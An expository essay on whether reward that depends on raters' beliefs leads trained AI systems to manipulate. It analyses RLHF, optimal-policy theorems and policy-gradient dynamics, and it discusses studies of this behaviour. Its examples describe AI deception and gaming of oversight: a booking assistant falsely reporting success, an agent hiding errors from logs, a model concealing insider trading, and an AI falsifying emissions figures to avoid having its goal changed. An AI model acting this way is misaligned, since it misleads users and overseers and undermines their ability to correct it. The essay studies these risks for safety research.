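# Does an incentive to influence beliefs mean that trained AI systems will manipulate?

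## What it means to have an incentive to influence beliefs

An AI system has an incentive to influence beliefs when changing what somebody believes would raise the score its developers use to train it. This is common, because developers train chatbots partly on ratings from people, who can only rate what they think happened. Some researchers infer that systems trained this way will learn to manipulate their raters. Others answer that training strengthens only behaviour that occurs during training, so a system that never tries manipulation may never learn it, even if it would raise the score. Much of the disagreement is over how much an incentive implies about what a system will learn.

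### Policies, rewards and raters

A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) write it as a function that takes the current state of the world and returns a probability for each possible action. In a chatbot, the policy is a neural network, the state is roughly the conversation so far plus any output from software tools, and the action is the next message. A reward is a number assigned to an outcome. Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust a policy to collect more reward. The system acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable.

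Rewards may arrive over many steps, so they have to be added up. The sum, which Lang and colleagues call the return, is

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R(s₀) is the reward in the first state, R(s₁) the reward in the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A larger γ gives a longer training horizon. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts for each action, and the training is myopic. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A policy that no other policy beats on that measure is an optimal policy, whether or not any training process would find it.

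For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem in two steps. Developers first fit a reward function to people's judgements, then train the system to score well on it. An observer is any person or system whose beliefs the AI can affect. Observers include the person who gives the feedback, a customer, and a second AI model that grades the first one's work.

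Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, and the airline's reservation tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The chatbot can admit the failure or write "booked". Suppose also that admitting the failure gets an average rating of 0.1 and a false "booked" gets 0.9, a gap of 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) Williams, Carroll and colleagues built this scenario as a training environment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In their version, a language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10, and those ratings supply the reward. Their booking tool always fails, which they concede is unrealistic. A real chatbot would face this choice far less often.

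The false message scores well because the user is rating a belief. Lang and colleagues have a formula for this, in the common form of RLHF where a person compares two transcripts and picks the better one. If A and B are the returns that the person believes the two transcripts had, the probability of picking the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − B)))

where β measures how reliably the person picks whatever looks better to them. Put in 0.9 and 0.1 as the believed returns, with β at 5, and the false confirmation wins about 98% of the comparisons. The user has no ticket in either case. A rater who could read the tool's output would put different numbers into the same formula, and the advantage would disappear or reverse.

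Ratings are gameable feedback when harmful or misleading conduct can raise them. This can happen in the example even if the user is careful and skeptical, because the user cannot see the error.

### Influence, manipulation and deception

Admitting the failure also changes the user's beliefs. Before the message the user probably assumed that the booking had gone through, and after it they know that it hasn't. Influence means any change in an observer's beliefs that the system causes, good or bad. Plenty of useful software is built to influence beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that picks the order of maths exercises. It is designed to have an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one. So an incentive to influence beliefs is not in itself a reason for alarm.

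Manipulation is influence that works by distorting, withholding or arranging information so as to undermine informed judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Carroll and colleagues put more weight on covertness, and count influence as persuasion when the person knows about it and agrees to it.

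People can manipulate others using only true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a speaker who brings up real, recent crashes to keep somebody off a plane. Williams and colleagues report similar replies from the booking assistant, which asks after a failed call whether the user is sure about going to New York in this weather. Such a reply may contain no lie, but it steers the user away from the booking and so from finding out about the error.

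Deception is the form of manipulation that works through false beliefs. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A chatbot that once garbles a tool's output and reports a booking by mistake has misled the user but not deceived them in this sense, because the error isn't systematic. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also titled *AI Deception*, suggest three signs that distinguish deception from such mistakes: the false message becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the observer believes and does. An assistant that writes "booked" after failed calls only when the user can't see the log would show the first sign fairly clearly.

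It is unsettled whether any of this requires intent. Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their definitions, while Park and colleagues don't require that the system literally have beliefs or goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a middle position and infers belief from behaviour, so that an agent is persuading if it acts as though its claim were true and deceiving if it doesn't. By that test, an assistant that writes "booked" and then quietly tries the reservation tool again is deceiving, whatever goes on inside it. The behavioural reading is the useful one for studying what training produces, because reward acts on behaviour and because Carroll and colleagues find no agreed way to measure intent.

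### Present, revealed, pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change the data they later receive, such as a news recommender that shifts its readers' tastes. Its experiments examine when such systems learn to exploit this effect. To describe the results, the paper divides the idea of an incentive into three stages, which are useful well beyond recommenders.

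A system has an incentive for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would raise its measured performance. The incentive depends on the scoring and the situation, and can exist even if the system has learned nothing. In the booking example, a false "booked" averages 0.9 and honesty averages 0.1, so the incentive has a size of 0.8. Now suppose that a share p of users check their airline account before rating the chat, and give a 0 when they find no booking. The false "booked" then averages 0.9 × (1 − p), so the incentive disappears only when p reaches 8/9, or nearly nine users in ten. Showing every user the tool's output would probably remove the incentive too.

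An incentive is revealed if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. Otherwise it is hidden. Myopic training can hide an incentive. Suppose the assistant sends two messages in the conversation. In the first, it can either ask for the travel dates, which the user rates 0.5, or reassure the user that it is reliable, which the user finds tiresome and rates 0.4. In the second, it falsely says "booked". A reassured user accepts this without question and rates it 0.9, while a warier user rates it 0.6. Reassurance therefore gets a higher total rating, 1.3 rather than 1.1. But a myopic algorithm credits each message only with its own rating, so it will keep favouring the question about dates, however large the network and however long the training.

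Myopic training gives only partial protection. In the one-message version, the 0.9 arrives immediately, so it still counts under myopic training. Such training may even encourage the false message, because the furious complaint from the airport comes too late to count.

Finally, an incentive is pursued if the trained system performs the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues point out that a revealed incentive may still go unpursued because of limited capacity, too little data or chance. This can happen when exploration, the sampling of varied behaviour during training, rarely produces the behaviour. If the assistant starts out writing a false "booked" once in a million failed calls, and training contains a thousand failed calls, it will almost certainly never receive the 0.9 reward for doing so, and the algorithm will have nothing to reinforce. With a billion failed calls, it would have about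 a thousand examples. The definition of a revealed incentive assumes "enough experience", and a real training run may fall far short of that.

A system may also lack the capacity to manipulate. If users believe a false confirmation only when the flight number, date and price fit together, a small network might be unable to produce a convincing one, and its attempts would earn poor ratings. Training can also settle on a strategy that is adequate but not the best. For example, an assistant might earn a steady 0.4 by responding to every failed call with another question about seat preferences, and training might stop there.

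It is hard to tell from an assistant's behaviour which kind of incentive it had, if any. An assistant that always admits its errors may have had no incentive to conceal them, a hidden incentive, or a revealed one that it didn't learn to pursue during training. Krueger and colleagues note that when a learner fails to pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden or the learner lacked capacity, training or luck. The distinction matters because if the incentive was revealed, longer training could lead the assistant to pursue it even if the reward stayed the same.

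Manipulation also doesn't prove that a system was rewarded for it. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a good deal of manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues list imitation as a separate cause.

### Incentives that arrive after training

The incentives discussed so far come from the training signal. An incentive can also come from a goal that someone gives the system after training. For example, an airline might instruct its booking assistant to keep complaints at zero this week. Falsely telling a customer that a flight is booked would serve that goal, at least until the customer found out. But no ratings are updating the network at this stage, so what the assistant does depends on how its earlier training taught it to treat instructions, errors and customers.

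Many demonstrations of AI deception are of this second kind, in which the prompt sets the goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which experimenters told a model to manage a stock portfolio, put it under pressure with an email about poor results, and gave it an insider tip. When the model later reported its trade to its manager, it sometimes concealed the reason for it. In a study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind prompted a model to covertly push people towards one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. One version of the prompt told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. Another gave it a similar covert goal but listed no techniques, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

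These experiments are evidence about what a trained model does with a goal, but only weak evidence about why it does so. A model might conceal an insider trade because ratings rewarded concealment during training, or because its training text included many stories about traders. The stages in Krueger and colleagues' scheme also apply only partly, since a run-time incentive can be present and pursued but there is no learning algorithm for it to be revealed to.

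### The disputed inference

Chen, Fang and colleagues come close to claiming that an incentive makes manipulation inevitable. They write that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors when triggered by external conditions". Williams and colleagues say that systems trained to maximise a reward signal are "inherently incentivized" to influence its source, but this does not establish that the systems will do so. They also grant that manipulation would not be guaranteed even if every user gave gameable ratings, because their training method finds higher-reward behaviour only by random sampling. Carroll and colleagues say outright that the existence of an incentive does not imply that a system will act on it.

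Getting from the incentive to the conduct takes several premises, which people who state the inference quickly tend to run together:

1. Presence: in some situations a message that distorts the observer's beliefs earns more reward than an honest one.
2. Credit: training counts that extra reward in favour of the messages that brought it about, so that the incentive is revealed and not hidden.
3. Sampling: during training the system produces such messages often enough for the reward to strengthen them.
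4. Ability: the policy has the capacity to learn them, which may include predicting what the observer can see and will believe.
5. Transfer: what training has strengthened carries over to situations, and perhaps to kinds of manipulation, that training did not contain.

The conclusion that the trained system will manipulate in situations like those in training depends on the premises of presence, credit, sampling and ability. For new situations, it also depends on transfer.

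## The argument from optimal policies

The strongest argument that belief-dependent reward favours manipulation sets aside two of the premises above, sampling and ability. Its proponents identify the policy that would score best out of all possible policies, then work out what it would do to the observer's beliefs. They don't follow a training run, so they can prove results without knowing anything about the network or its training data.

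### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram maps a decision problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which one node stands for the system's decision, at least one stands for its utility (the score that an optimal policy maximises), and the rest stand for the other relevant variables. An arrow from A to B means that A can affect B directly. Arrows into the decision node show what the system observes when it chooses. For the booking assistant, an arrow runs from the message to the user's belief, and another from that belief to the rating. An arrow also runs from the tool's error to the message, because the assistant can see the error, but none runs from the error to the user's belief.

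The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if control over X is a means to utility. Written out, with the notation slightly simplified, the condition is that for every optimal policy

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where U is the total utility, o is what the system observes when it decides, and X_d is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. The right-hand side is the utility the optimal policy can expect. The left-hand side is the utility it could expect if everything else stayed the same but X took the value that decision d would have given it.

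In the booking example, the optimal message is the false "booked", so the right-hand side is 0.9. Let d be the honest message. On the left-hand side, the user still reads "booked" but believes what the honest message would have led them to believe, that there is no ticket. If the rating depends only on this belief, it falls to 0.1. The two sides differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's belief. If the rating came instead from a grader who reads the tool's log and never consults the user, changing the user's belief would not affect the rating, and there would be no such incentive. The assistant's messages would still change what the user believes, but only as a side effect, which the definition does not count.

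An instrumental control incentive also doesn't describe an agent's motives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. The incentive concerns whether optimal policies would do better or worse with control over the variable.

Developers often don't know the numbers that go into the formula, but there is a test that needs only the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to utility. The "only if" half is easy to prove. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the system does. If no path leads from X to utility, then changing X doesn't affect utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. A developer can therefore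 rule out an incentive to influence a user's beliefs from the design alone, provided that the diagram includes every real causal route.

The other half is weaker than it looks, because "admits" means only that at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. The proof constructs one such model, but others with the same diagram may lack the incentive. For example, if exactly eight in nine users check their airline account before rating, the message still changes beliefs and beliefs still change ratings, so the path is intact, but a false "booked" scores no better on average than an honest message.

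The test also can't compare the strength of different incentives, as Everitt and colleagues say, so an incentive worth 0.8 looks the same on the diagram as one worth a millionth. The path doesn't show whether the influence is good or bad either, since the program that picks maths exercises has the same path as the booking assistant.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

To find out whether the optimal policy actually misleads anyone, one has to say more about the people giving the ratings. Lang and colleagues do this for RLHF. In their model the system sees the full state of the world, while the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. Let G be the true return of a run, and let G_obs be the return that the rater expects after seeing the observation. Averaging over the runs that a policy produces gives two measures of the policy:

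J(π) = the average of G, and J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs.

The rater wants J to be high. But Lang and colleagues show that if the state determines the observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns a reward function whose optimal policies are the ones that maximise J_obs.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent installs software. It has already installed some graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can now stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips. It gains 10 points if the installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater would deduct a further point for a hidden failure if they knew about it.

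Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely will estimate the return at −2. If the log shows a failure, the rater knows the return is 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2.

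| After installing the drivers | True average return (J) | Average return as the rater sees it (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The rater would be better off with the agent that logs its errors, but the optimal policy under RLHF hides them, even if the rater is fairly suspicious. If the extra penalty for hiding is r, hiding remains optimal as long as the rater assigns a probability below 5/(5 + r) to a hidden failure. Here r = 1, so the threshold is 5/6. At that probability, the rater considers a log with no errors as bad as a logged failure. A rater could therefore think it 80% likely that the agent is hiding a failure and still rate it higher than if it had logged one.

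Lang and colleagues name two ways in which such a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. The agent that hides its errors exhibits deceptive inflation relative to the agent that logs them, because its average overestimation error is 1.5 rather than 0 and its J_obs is 4.5 rather than 3.5.

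A policy exhibits overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true return. This can happen when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. The agent ought to stop after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1, but the rater would see a quiet log and estimate the return at −4.4. RLHF instead favours a policy that attempts the installation with full logging, for a true return of −2.5, because the full log shows the rater that nothing was hidden. Making raters more suspicious may therefore only replace one bad policy with another.

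Their main theorem, Theorem 4.5, says that these are the only possibilities. Take a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and call it the honest optimum. Take another that is optimal for J_obs but not for J, and call it the rated optimum. If observations are deterministic, the rated optimum must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the honest one. The reasoning is short. For any policy,

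J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The rated optimum has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the honest optimum, so its left-hand side is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation lower. Higher overestimation with higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with lower J is overjustification.

The theorem describes what happens when the two optima differ, but doesn't show that they always do. They coincide if the rater sees everything relevant, or if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the run and reasons about it perfectly, a case that Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. The theorem doesn't guarantee deception either, since overjustification alone would satisfy it. The model also leaves out systems that tell the rater directly what they did, as the booking assistant does. Lang and colleagues mention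 such reports as a further problem, and including them seems more likely to make things worse than better.

They also tested the installation example on a computer. They fitted a reward function to the choices of a simulated rater, then computed the optimal policy for it. As they varied the penalty and the rater's suspicion, the policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the point given by the formula. But they computed the policy by value iteration, which works out the best action in every state from a full description of the environment, so it can't miss the option to hide errors. A system that learns by trial and error could miss that option because it never tried it.

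### When people's wishes can change too

The rater in the installation example has fixed preferences and is wrong only about the facts. Real people also change what they want, partly because of the systems they use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the person a state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a reward function that depends on θ. The system's actions can change θ, and therefore the standard by which the person judges those actions.

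In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob objects at first and rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure 100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third on. If the system's objective is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, the optimal policy over three or more steps is to convert him. Bob's high ratings are sincere, and nobody has to deceive him about the system's performance to get them.

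Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that might avoid this, and find a problem with the optimal policies of each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Earlier objections count for nothing, so even one exposure converts Bob |
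| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Early wishes become locked in, even if the person would have outgrown them |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping anyone improve on this, and some bad influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | In most of the examples the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
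| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often only inaction qualifies |

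The problem with initial reward is the least obvious. A system judged by someone's original wishes can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his original wish would turn him into someone who regrets it.

Carroll and colleagues liken the standard RLHF used on language models to final reward, because raters compare responses after reading them, when any persuasion has already had its effect. The correspondence is loose, since reading one answer rarely changes a person as much as the conspiracy theories change Bob.

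The examples in this comparison are tiny and their numbers are invented, so they show that each objective fails in some case, but not how often it would fail in practice. The last objective is defined to rule out harm as judged by each version of the person, so an optimal policy can avoid harmful influence, though the system may then be useless. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reward function the person could have and how each one arises. Even with that knowledge, none of the eight objectives separates good influence from bad unless somebody decides which is which.

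### Training arrangements that cut the path

If the incentive requires a path through beliefs, developers could try to remove that path. Everitt and colleagues do this on paper for a system that recommends posts and is scored by the number of clicks. Its posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. An emotional user may be easier to predict, so upsetting posts could lead to more clicks later. Everitt and colleagues propose replacing actual clicks in the score with the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't raise the score. But the model must describe the user as they were before any earlier posts changed them.

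Preventing a system's output from affecting its reward through people's beliefs is harder when training is meant to learn what people want, because people have to look at the output to judge it. This path clearly exists for a system that learns its goal while it works, by asking a person questions and presenting arguments. The arguments change the person's beliefs, which change the feedback that determines the reward.

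Judging every plan by the goal the system has today doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to manipulate. Imagine an AI that runs a company for its shareholders, who at first want only profit. If they learned how much the company pollutes, they would change the AI's goal, and its future actions would earn less profit. A policy that takes this into account scores better on today's goal if it reports false emissions figures. The causal path now runs from the report to the shareholders' beliefs, then to the new goal, the AI's later actions and the profit. This path disappears if the AI plans as though its goal will never change, but then its plans rest on a false assumption, and it may behave erratically when the goal does change.

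*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers a more selective remedy. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", and the training objective leaves out whatever the system gains by acting through that part. A simulation calculates the reward by comparing the system's action with a baseline action and counting only the effects that travel along permitted paths. In the booking example, the designer could mark the user's belief as delicate and choose showing them the tool's output as the baseline. A false "booked" would then earn the rating of a user who knows about the error, so it would lose its advantage of 0.8.

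This approach has drawbacks. An objective that ignores everything achieved through beliefs also does not reward informing people, so a tutor trained on it would have no incentive to teach. To fix this, the designer would have to separate the beliefs that the system may work through from those it may not, but beliefs are probably too interconnected to divide cleanly. The simulation also needs a model of how people's beliefs change, and for some kinds of manipulation, collecting the data would require manipulating people. Finally, a system can mislead people by accident even if it has no incentive to.

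Developers could also retrain from scratch, using people's ratings of one model's outputs only to train a new model. Anthropic has trained at least one assistant in roughly this way, for other reasons. The first model's messages may change the raters' beliefs, but those beliefs never affect its own reward, so it gains nothing by winning a rater's trust now to get more lenient ratings later.

Cutting the path through a person's live beliefs doesn't remove the gain from looking good. Suppose raters gave the first model 0.9 for a false "booked". The developers fit a reward function to those ratings and train a fresh model on it. The new model has no live rater to influence, but the reward function reproduces the raters' mistake, so the optimal message is still "booked". Similarly, in Lang and colleagues' installation example, the optimal policy for a reward function fitted to past comparisons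 hides its errors even though there is no live rater to influence. Cutting the path protects the person from some kinds of influence during training, but the optimal policy is just as misleading once somebody reads its messages.

### Optimal influence that helps

An optimal policy that controls what people see need not be harmful, however. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) shows this using a model in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it. The optimal assistant therefore serves the human's real interests rather than the human's impression of how things went.

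One of their examples closely resembles the one from Lang and colleagues. An assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so the human should skip it and get 0. With a log, the human can run it if the installation worked and skip it otherwise, for an average of 0.5. So the optimal assistant turns logging on and reveals its failures. The RLHF agent behaves differently because its objective rewards hiding errors, which both agents are able to do.

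Emmons and colleagues prove that even a perfectly aligned assistant must sometimes remove information. In their example, a human is choosing from a list of versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work with the human's other software but has no way to say so, so its optimal policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. Each deletion removes information, but a human who knows how the assistant filters the list learns more from the short list than from the full one. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't withhold information, even if individual actions do. If the assistant can talk to the human, it doesn't need to delete anything.

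Human error is another reason for an optimal assistant to leave out information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. A short summary shows which is better, and a full manual also gives the size of the difference. With the summary, the person expects the right setting to be worth 4 points and the wrong one 0. With the manual, they learn that the right setting is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. Assume also that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, following the formula that Lang and colleagues use for raters. With β at 1, the person averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the optimal assistant supplies the summary.

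In one of the less comfortable cases, the assistant makes a choice between two similar computers look like a choice between two different kinds, to find out which kind the human prefers. This serves the human's goals, but it is hard not to call it deception. Emmons and colleagues note that real assistants may be misaligned or perform badly, in which case the same interference could do harm.

### From the optimal policy to a trained one

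These papers prove that when a score depends on beliefs that can be wrong, or on wishes that the system can change, the policies that maximise it sometimes mislead or manipulate people. Lang and colleagues give exact conditions for one such case. These results support the premise of presence, and also the premise of credit wherever the objective counts the reward in question. The proofs don't show that training would arrive at these policies, so anyone who uses them to predict how trained systems behave has to assume that training gets close to the optimum.

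The assumption is reasonable, since developers train systems to raise the score and try to choose methods that do so. But a policy can score close to the optimum and still behave differently from the optimal policy. Suppose the booking tool fails in one conversation in a thousand. An assistant that handles everything else perfectly and always admits these failures loses 0.8 of a point in each of them, or 0.0008 per conversation on average. It is almost optimal and never manipulates anyone. If the tool failed in half of all conversations, the same assistant would lose 0.4 per conversation, and a policy could hardly come near the top score without lying. So even a nearly optimal score guarantees manipulation only if manipulation accounts for a large enough part of that score. Critics of the inference go further and deny that training searches for the highest score at all.

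## The argument that training only reinforces what it samples

The best-known statement of this view is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something that a trained system wants, when it is a number that the learning algorithm uses to change the policy. This leaves open whether the system will end up pursuing reward, and Turner thinks it mostly won't.

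### What reward does to a policy

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits behind the tidying, such as grabbing whatever looks like rubbish. Eventually the robot works out that the button changes its habits and that it could press the button itself. Turner doesn't see why it would, since its training has strengthened choices about rubbish and none about the button. If it has come to care about clean rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of cleaning.

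Turner argues against the expectation that trained systems will be reward-seeking, meaning that they will choose actions because those actions raise the reward signal, even if the task goes undone. A natural objection is that training selects for systems that collect a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that seek it. Turner gives two answers. First, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that aim to pass on as many genes as possible. Second, selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably comes with reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours collecting reward.

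The same is true of the booking assistant. As long as the reservation tool works, an assistant that writes "booked" because there is a ticket gets the same reward as one that writes it because the user will be pleased. They would write different things only when a call to the tool fails. The result of training therefore depends on how many failed calls it includes and on what the assistant happens to write after them.

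Theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement learning algorithms reach an optimal policy. Turner's example is value iteration, the method Lang and colleagues used to compute the agent that hides its errors. If a drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding, value iteration will eventually produce an agent that goes and takes it, because the algorithm calculates from a full description of the environment. But a system that learns from experience has to take the drug before the reward can change its behavior, and a system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Real training leaves many actions untried, so in Turner's view the theorems don't apply to it.

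This argument leaves open that trained systems may manipulate. If the assistant writes a false "booked" after a failed call and the user rates it 0.9, then on Turner's account, training will make false bookings more frequent. The assistant needn't care about ratings for this to happen, because it only has to have learned to write "booked" after a failed call. In the discussion under Turner's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo remarked that rewarding agents for lying will tend to make them less honest, and Turner accepted the common-sense point that developers shouldn't reward obviously bad behaviour.

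In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, although he had originally suspected that its main lessons held more widely. These methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected reward, without learning a model of what actions lead to. He names two examples: REINFORCE, one of the simplest, and PPO, which developers have often used for RLHF. The restricted claim doesn't cover systems that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions.

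### Learning to choose between two messages

For these methods, a small calculation shows how much depends on sampling. Suppose the assistant can send only two messages after a failed call: the false "booked", with an average rating of 0.9, and the honest admission, with 0.1. The policy stores a number for each message, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities:

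p = e^F / (e^F + e^H)

where p is the probability of the false report, F is its logit and H is the logit of the honest message. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for a policy of this kind. Each logit changes at a rate proportional to

(the message's probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

The average reward is 0.1 + 0.8p. The false report beats this average by 0.8(1 − p), and the honest message falls short of it by 0.8p. So F rises at the rate 0.8p(1 − p), H falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 2(0.8)p(1 − p). The probability p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as this gap, which gives

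dp/dt = 2(0.8)p²(1 − p)²

where t measures the amount of training. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of t is a hundred updates.

In this equation, a message's probability grows in proportion to the reward gap and to the square of its current probability. A message that the assistant sends one time in a million therefore gains probability about a hundred million times more slowly than one it sends one time in a hundred, even though both would earn the same rating.

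Solving the equation gives the time needed to go from a starting probability p₀ to 50%:

t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / 1.6

From 1%, this is about 68 units. From one in a million, it is about 625,000, and lies stay rare for nearly all of that time. After 600,000 units, the assistant would still lie after only one failed call in 40,000. But once the rate of lying reached 1%, it would take only about 135 more units to reach 99%. A developer who tested the assistant while lies were still rare could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the reward was safe.

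The calculation makes a rare message more likely to be reinforced than it would be in real training, because the exact gradient averages over every message the policy might send, however improbable, while real training uses only the messages it sampled. In 100,000 failed calls, an assistant that starts with a 1% chance of writing a false report will write about a thousand of them even without reinforcement. An assistant that starts at one in a million has about a 10% chance of writing even one. A single false report would also be too few to make the behavior common, since at a learning rate of 0.1, a rating of 0.9 would raise its probability from 1 in a million to only about 1.17 in a million.

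With more than two messages, training can also first favor a message that doesn't earn the most reward. Mei and colleagues ran the exact gradient on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal within 100 updates. When they swapped those starting probabilities, the best action at first became less likely, and the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best. If a false "booked" earned 1.0, an offer of a different flight earned 0.9 and a bare admission earned 0.1, an assistant that began by offering other flights more often than it lied could learn to offer other flights. Its developers might well stop training before that changed.

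Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent eventually reaches the optimal policy, but how fast it does so depends on the starting probabilities. For problems with more than one situation, they also assume that training starts in every situation with some positive probability, a condition they call sufficient exploration. They give an example where leaving out a single situation means that the policy never improves there. Similarly, if the reservation tool never failed during training, the exact gradient for a policy with separate logits for each situation would not change the assistant's behaviour after failures. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) notes that even where the guarantee holds, convergence can take exponential time or longer.

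These waiting times are for one update rule, and others are faster. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies a rule that gives extra weight to actions that were both better than average and improbable. It proves that, for choices among a fixed set of actions, a limiting version of this rule escapes from a bad starting policy in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. If the wait were proportional to that logarithm, starting from a probability of one in a million would take about three times as long as starting from one in a hundred, rather than nearly ten thousand times as long. But even a faster rule can only reinforce messages that the assistant sends.

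### The pull of the starting model

So far the starting model has affected only how long the assistant takes to learn to lie. In RLHF it usually affects the optimal policy as well, because developers add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

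where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to the one that measured how reliable raters are.) The KL divergence measures how far π has moved. For each message, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average this over the messages that π sends. The optimal policy under this objective gives each message a probability proportional to

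π₀(message) × e^(reward/β).

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the same formula for choosing from any fixed list of actions, such as the assistant's two messages.

If β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of a false report by e⁸, or about 3,000. An assistant that initially lied after 1% of failed calls ends up lying after about 97% of them, and one that started at one in a million ends up at 0.3%. These are the best policies for the two starting models, so no amount of further training on the same objective would raise the second assistant's rate.

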